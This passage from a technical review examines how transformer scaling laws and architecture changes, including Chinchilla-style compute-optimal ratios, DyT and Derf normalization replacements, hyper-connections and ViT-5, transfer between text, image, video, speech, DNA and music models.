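| Text | Not fitted | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.73 |
| Images, 8×8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Images, 256 learned codes | 4.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Images, 1,024 learned codes | 3.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
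| Video, learned codes | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.69 |

The smallest images show what the formula means in practice. For 8×8 images the fit against model size is

$$L(N)=3.12+\left(\frac{80}{N}\right)^{0.24}$$

When $N$ is one billion parameters, the second term is about 0.02 nats per token. An 8×8 image has 192 tokens, so the reducible loss is about 4 nats per image, out of a total of about 600. If the formula's constant is the unpredictable part of the data, a billion-parameter transformer is therefore close to a perfect model of these tiny images. The same calculation for 32×32 images gives a reducible loss of 0.116 nats per token, or about 356 nats per image.

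Loss also falls more slowly with compute on larger images. Halving the reducible loss takes about 38 times as much compute for 8×8 images, where the exponent is 0.19, and about 1,000 times as much for 32×32 images, where it is 0.10.

The mathematics results show that a fitted constant $L_\infty$ can include errors that a different model or training set would remove. Each problem has one correct answer, so in principle none of the loss is irreducible, yet the fits give an $L_\infty$ of 0.14 nats against compute and 0.28 against model size. Henighan and colleagues measured these losses on problems harder than those in training, which may explain part of these values.

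Models can also keep improving at useful tasks when their loss is close to its floor. Henighan and colleagues trained their 32×32 image models further to classify ImageNet pictures, and the error rate kept falling smoothly with model size, well past the point where the pixel loss had flattened. A change to the architecture that only slightly lowers an image model's loss could therefore still make the model better at the tasks people use it for.

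### What differed between domains

Henighan and colleagues were most surprised by the last column of the table, which shows that the best model size grew as roughly $C^{0.7}$ in every domain, where $C$ is training compute. Compute is about $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens, so $D$ should grow as roughly $C^{0.3}$. With ten times the compute, the best model would be five times as large and trained on twice as many tokens. The exponents agree only loosely, ranging from 0.64 to 0.75. The exponent for 16×16 images is higher than those for both smaller and larger images, which looks more like measurement error than a property of the data.

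The researchers also varied the transformer with the kind of data. They made the image, video and mathematics models about ten times deeper relative to their width than language models, and they made the layers narrower. A language model's feed-forward layer is usually four times as wide as its vectors, but in these models it was the same width as the vectors, and the attention layer was a quarter of its usual width. By a simple count of the matrices, each layer had about a quarter of the weights of a language model's layer with vectors of the same length. The image and video models also used sparse attention, while the mathematics models used full attention. The formula still fit despite these changes, which is some evidence that it is general, but the study did not compare architecture variants beyond the models' proportions.

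In text, and from frame to frame in video, predictions improve steadily as the model sees more of the sequence, but this pattern does not appear in images. There, the loss is highest for the first pixels and is high again near the centre, where photographs tend to have their subject.

The text exponent of 0.048 looks much lower than the others, but it isn't comparable with them. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful irreducible loss for language, so that fit has no constant and describes the whole loss. A constant makes the whole loss fall more slowly than its reducible part. If $R$ is the reducible loss and $L$ the total, the exponent that one would see locally in the total is

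$$\alpha_{\text{total}}=\alpha\,\frac{R}{L}$$

With $\alpha=0.19$ and a quarter of the loss reducible, this gives 0.048, the same as the figure for text. Gundlach and colleagues did subtract an irreducible loss in their experiments on text, and they measured 0.093, close to the value for 32×32 images. Their models were far smaller, so the comparison is rough, but text may not be the outlier it appears to be in the table.

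### The Chinchilla revision

Henighan and colleagues had already found a sign that the 0.7 exponent could not hold forever. When they extended their curve of loss against compute, it eventually fell below the lowest loss that the corresponding amount of data should allow, so at least one of the fitted trends had to break down before that point.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022), usually called the Chinchilla study after the model it introduced, corrected the older exponent for text. It found that model size and data should grow at the same rate, each as about $C^{0.5}$, with about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. With 100 times the compute, the model should be 25 times as large and the data 4 times as large under the older exponent, while both should be 10 times as large under the revised one.

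Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, trace the error to a shortcut taken in both the early work on text and Henighan and colleagues' work on images. Both used the loss partway through a long training run as an estimate of the final loss of a shorter one. Training usually lowers the learning rate towards the end, and the loss drops with it, so a loss measured earlier is too high. At a small compute budget, this penalizes large models most, because they have barely started their planned run. The best model size for a small budget therefore looks too small, and its growth with budget looks too steep.

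Hoffmann and colleagues used several methods to avoid this. The most common one now is the IsoFLOP profile. Researchers fix a compute budget, train models of several sizes using exactly that much compute for each, and plot the loss against model size. The lowest point of the curve marks the best size for that budget. Repeating this for several budgets gives the exponent.

Another method fits the loss to model size and data together, as $L=E+A/N^{\alpha}+B/D^{\beta}$. Substituting $D=C/6N$ and minimizing over $N$ gives

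$$N_{\text{opt}}\propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If more parameters and more data reduce the loss at similar rates, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal and the exponent is close to 0.5. The formula doesn't require them to be equal, so researchers have to measure them for each kind of data.

### Next-pixel prediction after Chinchilla

Yan and colleagues repeated the pixel experiment with IsoFLOP profiles. They trained 35 models at each of three resolutions on 300 million images, using base designs of 10 million to 449 million parameters. At 32×32, the best model size grew as $C^{0.55}$, whereas Henighan and colleagues had found an exponent of 0.65. The best number of tokens per parameter was over 400, at least ten times the figure for text. Yan and colleagues explain this gap by arguing that a single pixel conveys much less than a word. A brown pixel could belong to almost anything,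 whereas the word "cat" stands for an animal with fur and whiskers.

Their fits predicted new results well. They forecast 46.39% accuracy on ImageNet for a run with five times the compute of any in the fit, and measured 46.41%. They also forecast a score of 244 on a measure of how realistically the model completes the bottom half of an image, where lower is better, and measured 240.

The best balance between model size and data also depended on what they measured. For classification at 32×32, model size should grow with compute as $C^{0.56}$, and for completing images as $C^{0.49}$. The paper says data must grow three to five times faster for generation, which overstates the difference between data exponents of 0.44 and 0.51. Its projections do show that generation needs about two and a half to four times as many images as classification at the same compute.

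Resolution mattered more. The exponent for classification rose from 0.46 at 16×16 to 0.53 at 32×32 and 0.66 at 64×64, and the exponent for completion from 0.45 to 0.48 and 0.57. The 0.53 comes from a second set of fits that included a smaller model, and its difference from the earlier 0.56 gives some idea of the uncertainty. The rise with resolution is several times larger than that difference, so a scaling law for images is incomplete unless it specifies their resolution.

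These models used parts from modern language models, including GEGLU and one-dimensional RoPE. The paper also lists RMSNorm, but the code in its appendix subtracts the mean, which makes it LayerNorm. Yan and colleagues did not train versions without these parts, so the models' success is not evidence that the parts help on pixels.

Learning about images from raw pixels still takes a lot of compute. Extending their fits by four orders of magnitude, Yan and colleagues project that $10^{24}$ operations would give an ImageNet accuracy of 54% at 16×16, 79% at 32×32 and 85% at 64×64. They note that MAE and DINO, two methods that work on image patches, reach accuracy comparable to the two higher figures with less than $5\times10^{20}$ operations, about 2,000 times less. For scaling research on such patch-based models, they cite Zhai and colleagues (2022) and Dehghani and colleagues (2023), who scaled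 vision transformers up to 22 billion parameters, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2023), who extended the search for the best model to its width and depth.

### Diffusion transformers for images

Most of the recent scaling studies of image generation use diffusion transformers, which are not GPT-style models. During training, the researchers mix an image $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, where $t$ is between 0 and 1. The model receives $x_t$ and learns to predict $x_1-x_0$, the direction from the noise to the image. Its loss is the average squared error of that prediction. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps in the direction it predicts. These models have no causal mask and their loss is not in nats, so the studies test whether scaling laws hold when the training task changes as well as the data.

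In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six such models to generate images from text descriptions. The models had from 60 million to 2 billion parameters and used up to about $10^{22}$ operations. A frozen compressor turned each 512×512 image into a 32×32 grid, or 1,024 tokens. The loss followed a power law plus a constant, and model size and data should grow at about the same rate, as in the Chinchilla study. The best ratio was about 200 image tokens per parameter. Different ways of fitting the same runs mostly gave ratios between 183 and 202, but allowing for noise in the evaluation widens the range to 180–270. The main fit excluded the smallest model because it did not follow the trend.

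Chickering and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues (2024), who concluded that diffusion models should grow faster than their data. Liang and colleagues fitted their curves to budgets below $10^{19}$ operations and extrapolated to larger ones. Chickering and colleagues' measurements begin at about that budget, which makes them the better guide for large models.

Training a model on twice the ideal number of tokens per parameter, at the same total compute, raised the loss by less than 0.5%. Too little data was much more harmful than too much. In one published set of language models, doubling the ideal ratio raised the loss by about 4%. The comparison is approximate, because a 1% increase in squared error and a 1% increase in a loss measured in nats don't represent the same drop in quality.

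Here too, the best ratio depended on the purpose. Growing the data faster than the model was better for FID, a common measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles real ones. Growing the model faster was better for CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its description.

Chickering and colleagues also varied the resolution, and found that the ideal ratio rose from 165 tokens per parameter at 256×256 to 247 at 768×768. The number of images needed still falls, because a larger image has many more tokens. A model of 100 million parameters would need about 64 million images at the lower resolution and 11 million at the higher one. They assumed in this experiment that model size and data grow at equal rates, so it doesn't test Yan and colleagues' finding that the exponent itself changes with resolution. The ratio at 512×512 was 235, compared with about 200 in the main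 experiment, so differences of that size are probably within the error.

Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, obtained nearly the same exponent with a very different design. Their model replaces most of its attention layers with a cheaper mechanism and uses a mixture of experts, so they counted only the parameters active for each token. Three methods of estimation gave exponents of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.52 for images. Their fitted loss was

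$$L=0.126+\frac{5.28}{N^{0.315}}+\frac{33.8}{D^{0.336}}$$

and the formula from the previous section turns these exponents into $0.336/(0.315+0.336)=0.516$. The same fit implies that a model with a billion active parameters should train on about 83 billion image tokens. That is well below Chickering and colleagues' ratio, though still four times the ratio for text. With different architectures, compressors and ways of counting parameters, the two studies agree on the growth rate much better than on the ratio.

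### Video

The estimates disagree most for video. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, found that the best model size grows with compute $C$ as only $C^{0.41}$, so data should grow faster than the model. They fitted this law to models of 17 million to 260 million parameters, choosing the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size and amount of data. The law predicted the loss of a run with 1.07 billion parameters to within 0.03%, and of a longer run with 0.72 billion to within 0.15%.

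When they kept the batch size and learning rate fixed, they overestimated the best model size, and the overestimate grew with the compute budget. Their reported errors imply an exponent of about 0.52 without tuning. At $10^{22}$ operations, the best model size under the tuned fit was 40% smaller, for about the same loss. Tuning alone moved the exponent by 0.11, half the distance between the early estimate for text and the Chinchilla revision.

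Ge and colleagues found the opposite tendency. Their exponents for video were 0.54 to 0.56, slightly higher than for images, and they suggest that a video model needs extra capacity to track objects and camera movement. This evidence is weak because when they refitted the loss surface on random subsets of their runs, the middle 80% of the video exponents ranged from 0.47 to 0.80.

A third study covers a much narrower kind of video. Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, trained more than 200 diffusion models on footage from car cameras, with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. With the amount of training fixed, the loss followed

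$$L(N)=0.0595+0.1041\,N^{-0.2125}$$

where $N$ is in millions of parameters. The loss fell much faster with longer training, at an average exponent of 0.74, although each model soon approached a floor that only a larger model could lower. They did not fit model size and training length together. If a single surface does describe both, these exponents give a best model size that grows as about $C^{0.78}$, higher even than Henighan and colleagues' figure for video.

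Besnier and colleagues then used their scaling laws to predict the loss of a model with 9 billion parameters, eight times larger than any in the fit. They predicted 0.0753 and measured 0.0781, an error of 3.6%. But the 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828, so the larger model achieved only about 60% of the predicted improvement. They had to lower the learning rate partway through to keep training stable, which probably accounts for some of the shortfall.

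They also tested what happens when data run out, which matters for any domain with less material than the web has text. Keeping the amount of training fixed, they cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so a 135-million-parameter model saw each clip about 200 times. The loss rose from 0.0939 to 0.0980. They call repetition on this scale harmless, but the increase is about 70% as large as the reduction they got from roughly doubling that model's size. It is still small for a 99% cut in footage. With only 5.5 hours, performance fell sharply. Chickering and colleagues likewise describe diffusion models as much more tolerant of repeated data than language models, so this result may not apply to a GPT-style model.

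Developers already rely on fitted scaling laws despite the disagreements about them. *HunyuanVideo* (2024) describes training seven diffusion transformers, with 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, to work out the best model and dataset sizes for a given amount of compute.

### How much of the difference comes from the data?

The table compares the revised estimates. The ratio for Yin and colleagues comes from their 0.72-billion-parameter test run, which was close to the best size for its budget.

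| Study | Data and training task | Exponent for best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Text, next token | 0.50 | 20 |
| Yan and colleagues | 32×32 images, next pixel | 0.55 | Over 400 |
| Chickering and colleagues | 512×512 images, diffusion | 0.47 to 0.49 | About 200 |
| Ge and colleagues | 256×256 images, diffusion | 0.48 to 0.52 | About 83 |
| Ge and colleagues | Video, diffusion | 0.54 to 0.56 | About 83 |
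| Yin and colleagues | Video, diffusion | 0.41 | About 195 |

Most of the exponents lie within 0.1 of the value for text. Yin and colleagues changed theirs by about that much through tuning, so the remaining differences can't confidently be attributed to the data. The training task may also contribute. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that diffusion models of text should grow faster with compute than GPT-style models of text. Comparing a GPT-style language model with a diffusion model of images changes both the data and the task, and the change of task can shift the exponent by itself.

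The ratios differ far more, from 20 to over 400, and here the type of data clearly matters, if only through the choice of token. A pixel, a compressed patch of 16×16 pixels and a piece of a word hold very different amounts of information. A compressor that packed more information into each token would presumably change the ratio even if the images stayed the same.

This affects how to test an architecture variant outside text. Suppose someone compares SwiGLU with a plain feed-forward layer in an image model and trains both on 20 tokens per parameter, the rule for text. Both models would stop at a tenth of the training that Chickering and colleagues recommend. The comparison would favour whichever version learns faster at the start, even if its lead would not last. In Shazeer's experiments on text, for example, GELU's early lead over the plain layer had disappeared by the end of training.

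## What happens when one change is tested in several domains at once?

A few research groups have tested the same change on several kinds of data, usually a change that they had invented themselves.

### Sparse attention on text, images and music

An early example is *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* by Child, Gray and colleagues at OpenAI (2019), who wanted to train GPT-style models on sequences of tens of thousands of tokens. The computation required for full attention grows with the square of the sequence length $n$, so they divided the work between two kinds of attention head. In their strided pattern, one head attends to the previous $l$ positions and the other to every $l$-th earlier position, where the stride $l$ is close to $\sqrt n$. Information from any earlier token can still arrive in two steps, but the total computation grows only as $n\sqrt n$. With a stride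 of 128, the last token in a sequence of 12,288 attends to about 224 positions instead of all 12,288.

The strided pattern suits images because the pixel a fixed distance back in the sequence can be the one directly above. In text, the token exactly 128 places back has no special relevance. A fixed pattern was therefore designed for text, which cuts the sequence into blocks. Each position attends to its own block and to the last few positions of every earlier block, which come to hold a summary of that block.

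They compared both patterns against full attention on Wikipedia text, read as raw bytes, and on the 32×32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-10. Losses are in bits per byte (lower is better), and speeds are relative to full attention.

| Attention | Loss on text | Speed on text | Loss on images | Speed on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2.82 | 1.0 |
| Fixed | 0.99 | 2.4 | 2.85 | 1.1 |
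| Strided | 1.13 | 3.7 | 2.80 | 1.4 |

The pattern that did best on images did worst on text, and vice versa. On images, the strided pattern's loss was 0.02 lower than full attention's, about five times the spread between the strided pattern's three random seeds, although full attention has only one reported result. Full attention's slightly higher loss is surprising, because it could in principle learn to ignore the same positions. Child and colleagues suggest either that the sparse patterns suit the data or that full attention was harder to train. The speed gain also differed between images and text, mainly because the text sequences were four times as long.

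They also trained the strided version on recordings of classical music, where five seconds of sound took 65,536 tokens. It reached 1.97 bits per byte, but they trained no full-attention model for comparison. The result shows that a transformer can model raw audio at this length, but not whether the strided pattern is a good choice for it.

### Replacing normalization with a tanh curve

*Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of a single change, covering images, speech, DNA and text. The researchers first plotted LayerNorm's outputs against its inputs in trained models. Each token's points lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm only shifts and rescales the token's vector. Tokens with more widely spread values have flatter lines, and in the deeper layers the lines together form an S-shaped curve much like tanh. About 99% of the values fall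 in the nearly straight middle of the curve, and LayerNorm squashes the rest.

They then replaced every normalization layer with the curve itself, which they call Dynamic Tanh, or DyT:

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

Here $\alpha$ is one learned number per layer, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned gains and offsets that LayerNorm already has. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the tanh turns an input of 0.2 into about 0.1 and an input of 50 into 1. DyT treats each number separately, so it doesn't compute a mean or standard deviation.

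In the table, ViT is a vision transformer, DiT is a diffusion transformer, and wav2vec 2.0 is a transformer that learns from unlabelled speech. The baseline is each model's usual normalization, which is RMSNorm for LLaMA.

| Data | Model | Measure | Normalization | DyT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ViT-B | Accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% |
| | ViT-L | Accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% |
| Image generation | DiT-B | FID (lower is better) | 64.9 | 63.9 |
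| | DiT-L | FID | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| | DiT-XL | FID | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Speech | wav2vec 2.0 Base | Loss | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| | wav2vec 2.0 Large | Loss | 1.92 | 1.91 |
| DNA | HyenaDNA | Accuracy | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| | Caduceus | Accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Text | LLaMA 7B | Loss | 1.59 | 1.60 |
| | LLaMA 13B | Loss | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| | LLaMA 34B | Loss | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| | LLaMA 70B | Loss | 1.45 | 1.45 |

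DyT performs about as well as normalization in almost every test, but never clearly better. The largest gain in accuracy is half a point, on ViT-L, and the results give only one figure per model, with no spread between seeds. Changing the learning rate can make as much difference. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues tuned it, the accuracy of a DyT ViT-B pretrained to reconstruct hidden image patches rose from 83.2% to 83.7%. The DNA results are little evidence about transformers in particular, because HyenaDNA relies on long convolutions and Caduceus on a state-space model.

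What DyT may offer is speed. In a benchmark on one graphics processor, LLaMA 7B trained about 8% faster with it than with RMSNorm.

### Why only the language models needed special settings

For every model except LLaMA, the researchers started $\alpha$ at 0.5 and left the other training settings alone. For LLaMA, they chose the starting values after trial runs on 30 billion tokens. They set $\alpha$ to 0.8 in the attention blocks and 0.2 elsewhere for LLaMA 7B, and to 0.2 in the attention blocks and 0.05 elsewhere for LLaMA 70B. They also added a learned scaling factor after LLaMA's token embeddings. The text version of DyT is therefore slightly different from the others, and it received tuning that the RMSNorm baseline did not.

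Text itself may not be the reason. The researchers trained LLaMA models of several widths and depths, and found that the best starting value depended on the width, meaning the length of each token's vector, and hardly at all on the number of layers:

| Width | Best start in attention blocks | Best start elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2,048 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4,096 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

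Language models with a width of 1,024, the same as ViT-L, worked best when $\alpha$ started within the range of 0.5 to 1.2 that generally worked for images, speech and DNA. Zhu, Chen and colleagues suspect that language models are sensitive to the starting value because they are so much wider than the other models. Image models show a hint of the same trend, since ViT-L failed to train when $\alpha$ started above 0.6 unless the learning rate was lowered. The researchers did not train an image model as wide as LLaMA, which would have separated the effect of width from the effect of the data.

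### A curve chosen on images

Several months later, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, looked for a better curve than tanh. Experiments on ViT-B suggested that a good curve should be centred on zero, bounded, responsive to small inputs and always rising or always falling. They then compared 16 such curves on one image classifier and two image generators. The winner, which they named Derf, uses the error function from statistics and a learned shift $s$:

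$$\text{Derf}(x)=\gamma\odot\text{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta$$

Because the search used only images, the results on other data are a fairly clean test of transfer. Derf raised ViT-L's accuracy from 83.1% to 83.8% and improved DiT-XL's FID from 19.9 to 18.9, though neither model was part of the search. It also raised the accuracy of the two DNA models by 0.5 and 0.4 points and lowered the speech loss by 0.02. On text, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters had a loss of 2.94 with either LayerNorm or Derf, even though the researchers had tuned the starting value of $\alpha$ for Derf.

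DyT did worse than both, at 2.97. A difference of 0.03 is not trivial on text, where SwiGLU's advantage in Shazeer's experiment was only 0.041. Width can't explain the gap, because GPT-2 is narrower than ViT-L and the researchers also tuned DyT's $\alpha$. DyT seems to match normalization less reliably on text than the LLaMA results suggest.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also measured each finished model's loss on its own training data. In all ten models they checked, normalization gave the lowest loss, followed by Derf and then DyT. They conclude that Derf helps by reducing overfitting, because it cannot adapt to each token's statistics and this limits how closely the model can fit its training set. The speech and text results are consistent with this explanation.

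| Model | LayerNorm, training data | LayerNorm, held-out data | Derf, training data | Derf, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 1.85 | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 1.82 | 1.92 | 1.86 | 1.90 |
| GPT-2 | 2.95 | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

With LayerNorm, the speech models did about 0.10 worse on new data than on their training data, and Derf cut that gap by at least half. GPT-2 had no such gap, so there was no overfitting for Derf to reduce. If this is the right explanation, Derf's benefit depends on how often a model sees the same examples, and the kind of data matters only indirectly. One could test this by training GPT-2 for many passes over a small text collection. If Derf then beat LayerNorm, their earlier tie on GPT-2 would have had little to do with language.

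### Learned replacements for normalization and softmax

*LENS* (Liu, Ullah and Kumar, 2026) replaced both normalization and the attention softmax with tiny neural networks to make hardware cheaper. Transformer chips need separate circuits for these two operations, whereas a small network runs mostly on the matrix-multiplication circuits the chip already has. A network with 32 hidden units replaces LayerNorm. It takes a token's vector and outputs two numbers, one to scale the vector and one to shift it. For attention, one small network reduces a row of scores to a single number, and a second uses that number to convert each score into a weight.

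LENS probably makes DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, slightly less accurate at classifying images. The original model classifies 72.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly. After the researchers swapped in the new parts and retrained it for 50 passes over the data, with the original model as a teacher, it reached 73.7%. The unmodified DeiT-Tiny reached 74.3% after 50 more passes, so the extra training accounts for the whole gain. A larger model, DeiT-Small, fell from 79.9% to 78.3% with LENS, even with the teacher.

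The comparisons between models trained from scratch avoid this problem, and in those LENS did better on images than on text. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer averaged 80.0% with LENS and 80.3% without it over five seeds. On CIFAR-100, it scored 53.0% with LENS and 51.2% without it, though results varied fairly widely between seeds. On text, LENS raised the loss of a 14-million-parameter Pythia language model by 0.13 nats, about three times the size of the improvement Shazeer got from SwiGLU. Starting the LENS model from the trained baseline and making a second pass over the text removed most of the deficit, but by then it had trained for twice as long as the baseline.

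The image models in these comparisons made 400 passes over their data, and the language model made one. LENS may need a long time to learn its replacement functions, or it may reduce overfitting as Derf seems to. Either would make it look better on images mainly because of the number of passes rather than the type of data.

### Changing the residual connections

The changes so far replace a part inside the block. Hyper-connections alter the residual path that links the blocks. In *Hyper-Connections* (2024), Zhu, Huang and colleagues keep $n$ copies of each token's vector, $h_1,\dots,h_n$. A layer $T$ reads a weighted mixture of the copies and adds its output to each of them in a different proportion, while the copies also mix with one another:

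$$\hat h_i=\beta_i\,T\Big(\sum_j a_j h_j\Big)+\sum_j A_{ji}h_j$$

The weights $\beta_i$, $a_j$ and $A_{ji}$ are learned. With one copy and every weight fixed at 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary residual connection, $h+T(h)$. The weights are the same for every input in the static version and depend on the token in the dynamic version.

The researchers developed the method for language models, where a mixture-of-experts model learned 1.8 times faster with it. On images they used two copies. The static version improved DiT-XL's FID from 2.36 to 2.18, close to the 2.13 of a model with nearly 50% more parameters. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline, since the original full-precision DiT-XL scored 2.27. These scores are far lower than those in the DyT table because the models trained for longer and used guidance, which steers each image more strongly towards its category. In classification,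 the dynamic version raised ViT-L's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.9%, and the static version raised it to 78.4%.

The ViT-L baseline is also weak, since the unmodified ViT-L in Zhu, Chen and colleagues' experiments reached 83.1% on the same benchmark. A better training recipe therefore raised accuracy more than twice as much as hyper-connections did. Nobody has shown how much of the 2.7-point gain from hyper-connections would remain with that recipe. Zhu, Huang and colleagues also saw the advantage in training loss shrink as the image classifier trained. They suggest that repeated passes over the same images leave less for the extra capacity to learn.

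A related change, Attention Residuals, has passed a test by outsiders. The Kimi Team proposed it for language models in 2026. It gives each layer a weighted mix of the outputs of all earlier layers, with softmax weights that depend on the token. In *Structured Residual Connectivity Matters for Diffusion Transformers*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) added it to a small image generator with 33 million parameters, and FID improved from 69.8 to 62.9. They were promoting a rival design and had no reason to favor this one, so their result is more convincing than a similar one from its inventors would be.

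The learned weights also differed from those in language models, where layers often draw mostly on their near neighbours. In the image generator, layers throughout the network drew on the earliest layers, and late layers tended to draw on the layer at the mirrored position in the first half. Liu, Ma and colleagues therefore built a version in which each layer in the second half draws only on its mirrored layer. It scored 62.5, about the same as the full method, and reduced the stored activations for the second half from 1.5 gigabytes to 289 megabytes. In a generator with 675 million parameters, the mirrored version improved FID from 18.9 to 15.1 and reached the baseline's later scores in up to 1.73 times fewer steps. The idea therefore carried over from text to images, and adapting it to the pattern found in the image generator greatly reduced the memory it needed.

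### Designing a transformer for one task and using it on another

The papers above each start with a change and look for places where it works. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, a paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead learned a change from each dataset. They replaced the activation function in the feed-forward layer with a flexible curve made of short straight segments, whose shape was learned during training. To keep the curve from suiting only one particular set of weights, they trained several models with different random seeds on a shared curve, fitting the weights to most of the training data and the curve to the rest. They then froze the curve and used it to train new models from scratch, on the same dataset and on others. They tried the same approach on the softmax in attention.

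In tests on small artificial tasks, models with a custom activation curve learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than a standard transformer, and their results varied much less between random seeds. But a curve learned on one task usually helped only on that task or a closely related one, such as addition with the digits reversed. Many curves did worse than the standard activation on other tasks.

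The pattern was the opposite for text and computer code. On simple children's stories, custom curves improved next-token accuracy at 11 of 12 model sizes, but usually by less than a percentage point. Gains were somewhat larger on code. A curve learned on one dataset worked about as well on the others, including when moved between English and code. Teney and colleagues conclude that the standard transformer is close to a good design for language, so there is less to gain from specializing.

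This is a reason to distrust large gains on artificial tasks when choosing changes to try on music or images, since a design can succeed on an artificial task by fitting it very closely. The good transfer between English and code is limited evidence that a change will carry over to music or images, because English and code are both text written by people. The models had at most a few layers, and the paper leaves vision and speech for later work.

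Softmax was harder to improve than the activation function. On the children's stories, its learned replacements at best matched it. LENS showed something similar on images, where replacing only softmax lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.5 points and replacing only LayerNorm lowered it by 0.15. This fits Tay and colleagues' finding on text that designs that don't change attention tend to scale better.

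### Which domains do authors report?

Researchers choose where to test their changes and which results to publish, and this makes transfer look more common than it is. Suppose a change has no effect, so each comparison with the baseline is a coin toss. If it were tested in five domains, it would beat the baseline in at least two of them 81% of the time. A paper that reported only those domains would look like evidence of a general improvement. A change that fails everywhere outside text may never appear in a paper that covers several domains, so the success rate in such papers is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of changes in general.

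The same problem also occurs in milder forms. The summary table on the first page of the Derf paper covers image classification, image generation and DNA, but leaves out text, where Derf only tied with LayerNorm. The introduction still lists language among the settings in which Derf "consistently surpasses" LayerNorm. The DyT and Derf papers also share two authors, and their LayerNorm results match to the last digit that both report. These results probably come from the same training runs. If so, one unlucky LayerNorm run would have made both replacements look good.

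However, several of the most informative results are ones that the authors had a reason to leave out. Child and colleagues reported that their strided pattern failed on text, and Liu, Ullah and Kumar reported the control that eliminated their gain on ImageNet. Results like these are easier to trust, but readers see them only when authors choose to report them. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues re-tested long lists of other people's changes on text. None of the papers here does the same across domains, and none tests written music. The only test on recorded music is by Child and colleagues, and it has no full-attention baseline.

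## Which language-model changes help image models?

*ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested seven changes to a plain vision transformer part by part, as the re-tests of 2021 and 2026 did for text. Five of the changes are common in language models: RMSNorm, SwiGLU, RoPE, QK-norm, and the removal of biases (the learned constants that a model adds when it computes queries, keys and values). The other two, LayerScale and register tokens, come from image research.

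The final design, ViT-5, adopts all of these changes except SwiGLU. With 87 million parameters, it classifies 84.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly. DeiT-III, a carefully tuned vision transformer of the same size from 2022, reaches 83.8%. The gap is 0.8 points at 22 million parameters and 0.4 at 304 million. ViT-5 gains more in segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. The score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, rises by 1.1 to 2.7 points.

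Wang, Ren and colleagues undid one change at a time to find out what each part contributes. The table gives the effect on ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points. The complete models score 82.16% (small), 84.16% (base) and 84.86% (large).

| Change to the complete model | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | −0.29 | −0.46 | −0.51 |
| No LayerScale | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
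| No two-dimensional RoPE | −0.34 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| No register tokens | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.25 |
| LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| No QK-norm | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Biases kept | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.06 |

They report no repeated seeds for any of these figures, so the run-to-run variation is unknown. In *VisionLLaMA*, Chu, Su and colleagues (2024) found that a large vision transformer varies little from run to run and treated gaps above 0.2 points as meaningful, though they did not publish the spread. By that rough rule, only the effects of SwiGLU, LayerScale and register tokens are clear in the large model.

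The comparison also favours the complete model. Wang, Ren and colleagues tried several settings for its LayerScale starting value, RoPE frequency and number of registers and kept the most accurate, but they report no such search for the reduced versions. If the complete model scored high by chance, all seven choices would look right. One result suggests that the noise is small. When they replaced LayerScale with a normalization step after each block, accuracy changed by only 0.02, 0.01 and 0.04 points at the three sizes. Three matches this close would be unlikely if single runs varied by 0.2 points.

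### How far copying a language model goes

Wang, Ren and colleagues also trained large models on 384×384 images using the parts lists of existing language and image models. Several of these lists differ by a single part, which makes them more informative than they look:

| Parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 84.85% |
| SwiGLU and two-dimensional RoPE | 85.63% |
| The same, plus RMSNorm | 85.66% |
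| The same, without biases (LLaMA's list) | 85.73% |
| The same, plus QK-norm (Gemma 3's list) | 85.75% |
| LayerScale only (DeiT-III's list) | 85.39% |
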